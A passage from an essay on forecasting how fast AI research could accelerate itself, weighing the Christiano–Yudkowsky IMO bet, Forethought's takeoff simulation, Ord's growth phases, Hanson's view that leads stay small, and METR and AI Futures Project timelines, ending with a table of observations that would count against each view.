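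The medals were also a smaller advance than they seemed. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Google's AI had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest that spring, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have won the bet even though AI was no worse at mathematics. Epoch AI did find progress in reliability, since each system had only one attempt and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

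Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. If he gave gold an 8% chance, then to be consistent he would have lowered that probability only to about 28% had there been no gold by 2025. He expected a gold to show that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the steady scaling of machine learning, and so could come in jumps. But the 2025 result was close to what existing models could already do, so it is poor evidence for a jump.

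Christiano also warned that the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. They had looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found none that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several outcomes that fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Those outcomes would distinguish the two views much better than a medal would, but probably too late to be useful. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon. He was responding to METR's report on Anthropic, which, unlike the Olympiad, is direct evidence about AI research.

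## What can be forecast about a sudden takeoff?

Even if AI progress speeds itself up, getting from human-level AI to AI far beyond it could take ten years. To forecast a takeoff of weeks or months, we need to know the return to research, r, and three more quantities: how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, how short each round of improvement can get, and how far software can improve. Whether the takeoff stays within one project is a separate question.

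### Years of progress in one year

Forethought's August 2025 simulation, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software progress immediately speeds up by some factor, and the feedback loop then speeds it up further or slows it down. As software nears its limits, r falls steadily to zero.

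| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Return to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before the limits | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| Response of progress to extra labour (λ, reduced because chips are fixed) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the first speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, they expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Forethought converts that average to a tenfold speed-up of software because it attributes half of recent progress to software. The researchers' separate estimates for each source of improvement implied a 28-fold speed-up, and a simple formula gave a 15-fold one. Forethought chose 8, lower than all three, as its middle estimate because weaker AI systems would already have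 made the easiest improvements.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. With equal weights, 900 times the labour then multiplies research effort by 30. The same increase in labour would multiply effort by only 10 at an elasticity of 0.83, and by 2 at 0.5. So a shortage of chips could shrink the first speed-up as well as weaken the loop.

Estimating the distance to the limits involves more guesswork. Forethought assumes that training the first such AI will take 10^28 operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of about 10,000-fold. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because an AI could learn from more and better data than any person and would not have a brain's physical constraints. It concedes that the total would far exceed any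 measured gain in training efficiency.

The simulation draws thousands of combinations from these ranges and calculates how many years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, would occur in a short period. Since software supplied only half of recent progress, three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. The last column below shows the results for the same ranges if the pace stayed at its initial level until software reached its limits.

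| Progress | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within a year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth within a year | 18% | 10% |
| 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

The best-known result, a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year, hardly depends on the feedback loop. At a constant pace, that much progress requires a sixfold initial speed-up, and 60% of the range for the initial speed-up is above six. The loop increases the speed-up in some draws and reduces it in others, and the two effects roughly cancel for this result. At the middle values, the pace rises by less than a third before it declines. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results, which are closer to what people usually mean by a sudden takeoff.

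This supports the "Garbage in, garbage out" objection that Davidson and Houlden raise themselves. If the inputs are mostly judgements, the results are too. They reply that readers should trust at most one significant figure and can enter their own inputs in an online version. They defend only the broad conclusion that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm.

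They also tested two variants. In one, the company has to retrain its models ever faster as progress speeds up, and the results hardly change. In the other, AI takes over research gradually, and the probability of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, presumably because this version uses a higher r and more distant limits. Both variants support the three-year result, but this adds little evidence because they use the same range for the first speed-up, which largely determines that result.

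### From human speed to machine speed

The retraining variant lets training runs get shorter without limit. If a run took three months and the pace then rose eightfold, the next run would have to finish in about eleven days. Ord describes the phases that growth might pass through if generation times have a minimum:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's pace.
2. AI does more of the research, so each round takes less time and the growth rate rises.
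3. Rounds can't get any shorter. If each still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

Only the second phase accelerates, and how much it accelerates depends on the minimum length of a round. Suppose every round doubles algorithmic efficiency and software can improve by a factor of 10^11, Forethought's middle value. Reaching that limit takes about 37 rounds. If no round can take less than two months, that is at least six years. If the minimum is a week, it could be about eight months. We can't work out the minimum from the return to research. We would need to know how long it takes to train and test a useful successor when people no longer slow the process down.

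The phases are a plausible sketch rather than a model fitted to data. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear. Software might also reach its limits before rounds reached their minimum length, in which case the exponential growth at machine speed would never appear.

Ord thinks even a steady tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade's worth of progress by humans alone into each year, could be dangerous. So people who want to prepare for rapid change can't wait for proof that r is above 1.

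### Would one project pull ahead?

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected AI to advance through many modest innovations, most of which would spread between competitors. Rivals hire each other's staff, read the same research and copy products that work, so a company with a good idea gains only a small, temporary lead. Yudkowsky expected one project's improvements to mainly help that same project make further improvements.

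Even if a follower copies everything the leader does after a fixed delay, the gap in capability between them can change, because it depends on how much the leader improves during that delay. Forethought estimates that effective computing power, which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be.

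| Copying delay | At the recent pace | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 100,000-fold |

A six-month lead leaves a rival still competitive at today's pace of progress, but it might be decisive at ten times that pace. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate Forethought quotes, thinks a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if copying speeds up along with research. It might, because AI systems could also help rivals work out what the leader did.

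The value of r cannot show whether one company would pull far ahead of the others, because r describes how strongly improvements feed back into further improvement, not who receives them. The whole industry could take off together if r were 2 and every discovery spread within a week. If r were 0.8 and one company kept a thirtyfold speed-up secret for a year, that company could pull far ahead even though its progress was slowing.

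The strongest reply to Hanson at present is that developers keep their improvements secret. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Hanson's belief that one developer's improvements can help another, but it also shows that a company is deliberately slowing their spread. A developer that copies an improvement also needs enough chips to use it, particularly if the best algorithms work only in large training runs.

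Theft could suddenly shorten the delay. Lifland and colleagues think if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Stolen weights would give the thief a complete AI researcher rather than a single idea. But the thief would have to steal each new version, and the leader could run more copies if it had more chips.

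There is little evidence about developers' leads over their rivals. Progress has sped up more at Anthropic than across all developers, possibly because it was getting more from AI than its rivals were. But Bot Mutiny reports another of METR's explanations, that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, which would make the comparison between companies unreliable.

### Forecasts on record

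In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, how likely effective computing power was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this tripling of the pace a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

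The groups agreed more, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when they imagined AI systems that beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. But when they imagined a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Those superforecasters doubted both the date of automation and its effect. With so few participants, replacing one or two of them could have moved either median considerably.

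The pilot's result may also be hard to score. The last period that could count begins in January 2027. METR's 2026 finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up uses progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the pilot's baseline is 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI's method had dated an earlier, nearly twofold speed-up to April 2024. Anthropic is already moving at well over three times the pilot's baseline if both speed-ups are real, but not if the earlier one came only from a change of benchmarks.

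#### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

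The forecast dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut his estimate of the time horizon such a system would need. He lowered it from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Forecasts depend heavily on that input and on the shape of the time-horizon trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) accepts that relying on time horizons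 had "huge weaknesses" and adds methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

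METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, and their median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date relies on a small tail of the model's original predictions, and such an unlikely result is also a reason to suspect the model or the measurement. When the group also required the histories to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later.

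Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They are less independent than they look, because several depend on evidence about the same company, Anthropic, whether from its staff's reports, its own measures of automation or METR's assessment.

#### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same assessment and estimates how much more productive researchers' labour must have become. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour productivity must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

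If this acceleration compounded, a simple extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. But using METR's 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers, the same calculation gives only about a threefold gain in labour, before accounting for easy ideas running out. The staff reports are also weak confirmation, because people have judged poorly how much AI helps them.

A tenfold or twelvefold gain would matter for the loop because it is close to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration. But the internal models behind the gain may also score higher on the index, which would reduce the gain per index point.

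Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

Scarce computing power could delay all these dates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on growing computing power. It uses OpenAI's projections of its own computing supply to predict that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The forecast assumes no software intelligence explosion.

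### What would count against each view

These forecasts disagree partly about events that should be visible by the end of 2028.

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027 | In late 2027, AI still makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Forethought: a takeover brings a large first speed-up | AI takes over all research at a company, but its software progress is less than twice as fast as in 2020–2024 |
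| Ord's phases: growth returns to an exponential when rounds stop getting shorter | The growth rate keeps rising for a year after generation times stop falling, with chips held fixed |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot: a tripled pace is unlikely | Progress in 2027 and 2028 together matches all the progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*: less growth in computing power slows AI down | Computing power grows much more slowly, but time horizons keep doubling as fast as before |
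| Hanson: innovations spread and leads stay small | One company's best model stays a year ahead of every rival, and the gap in capability widens |
| Yudkowsky: one self-improving project pulls far ahead | AI does nearly all the research at several companies, and they still overtake each other every few months |

Forethought's and Yudkowsky's views can be tested only after AI has taken over nearly all AI research. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2028, those views will remain untested, though a forecast that it would happen in 2027 will have failed. Public releases can't show which company is ahead, because a company can keep its best model for internal use. To find out, an outside auditor would have to score unreleased models from several companies on the same date, using the same tests.
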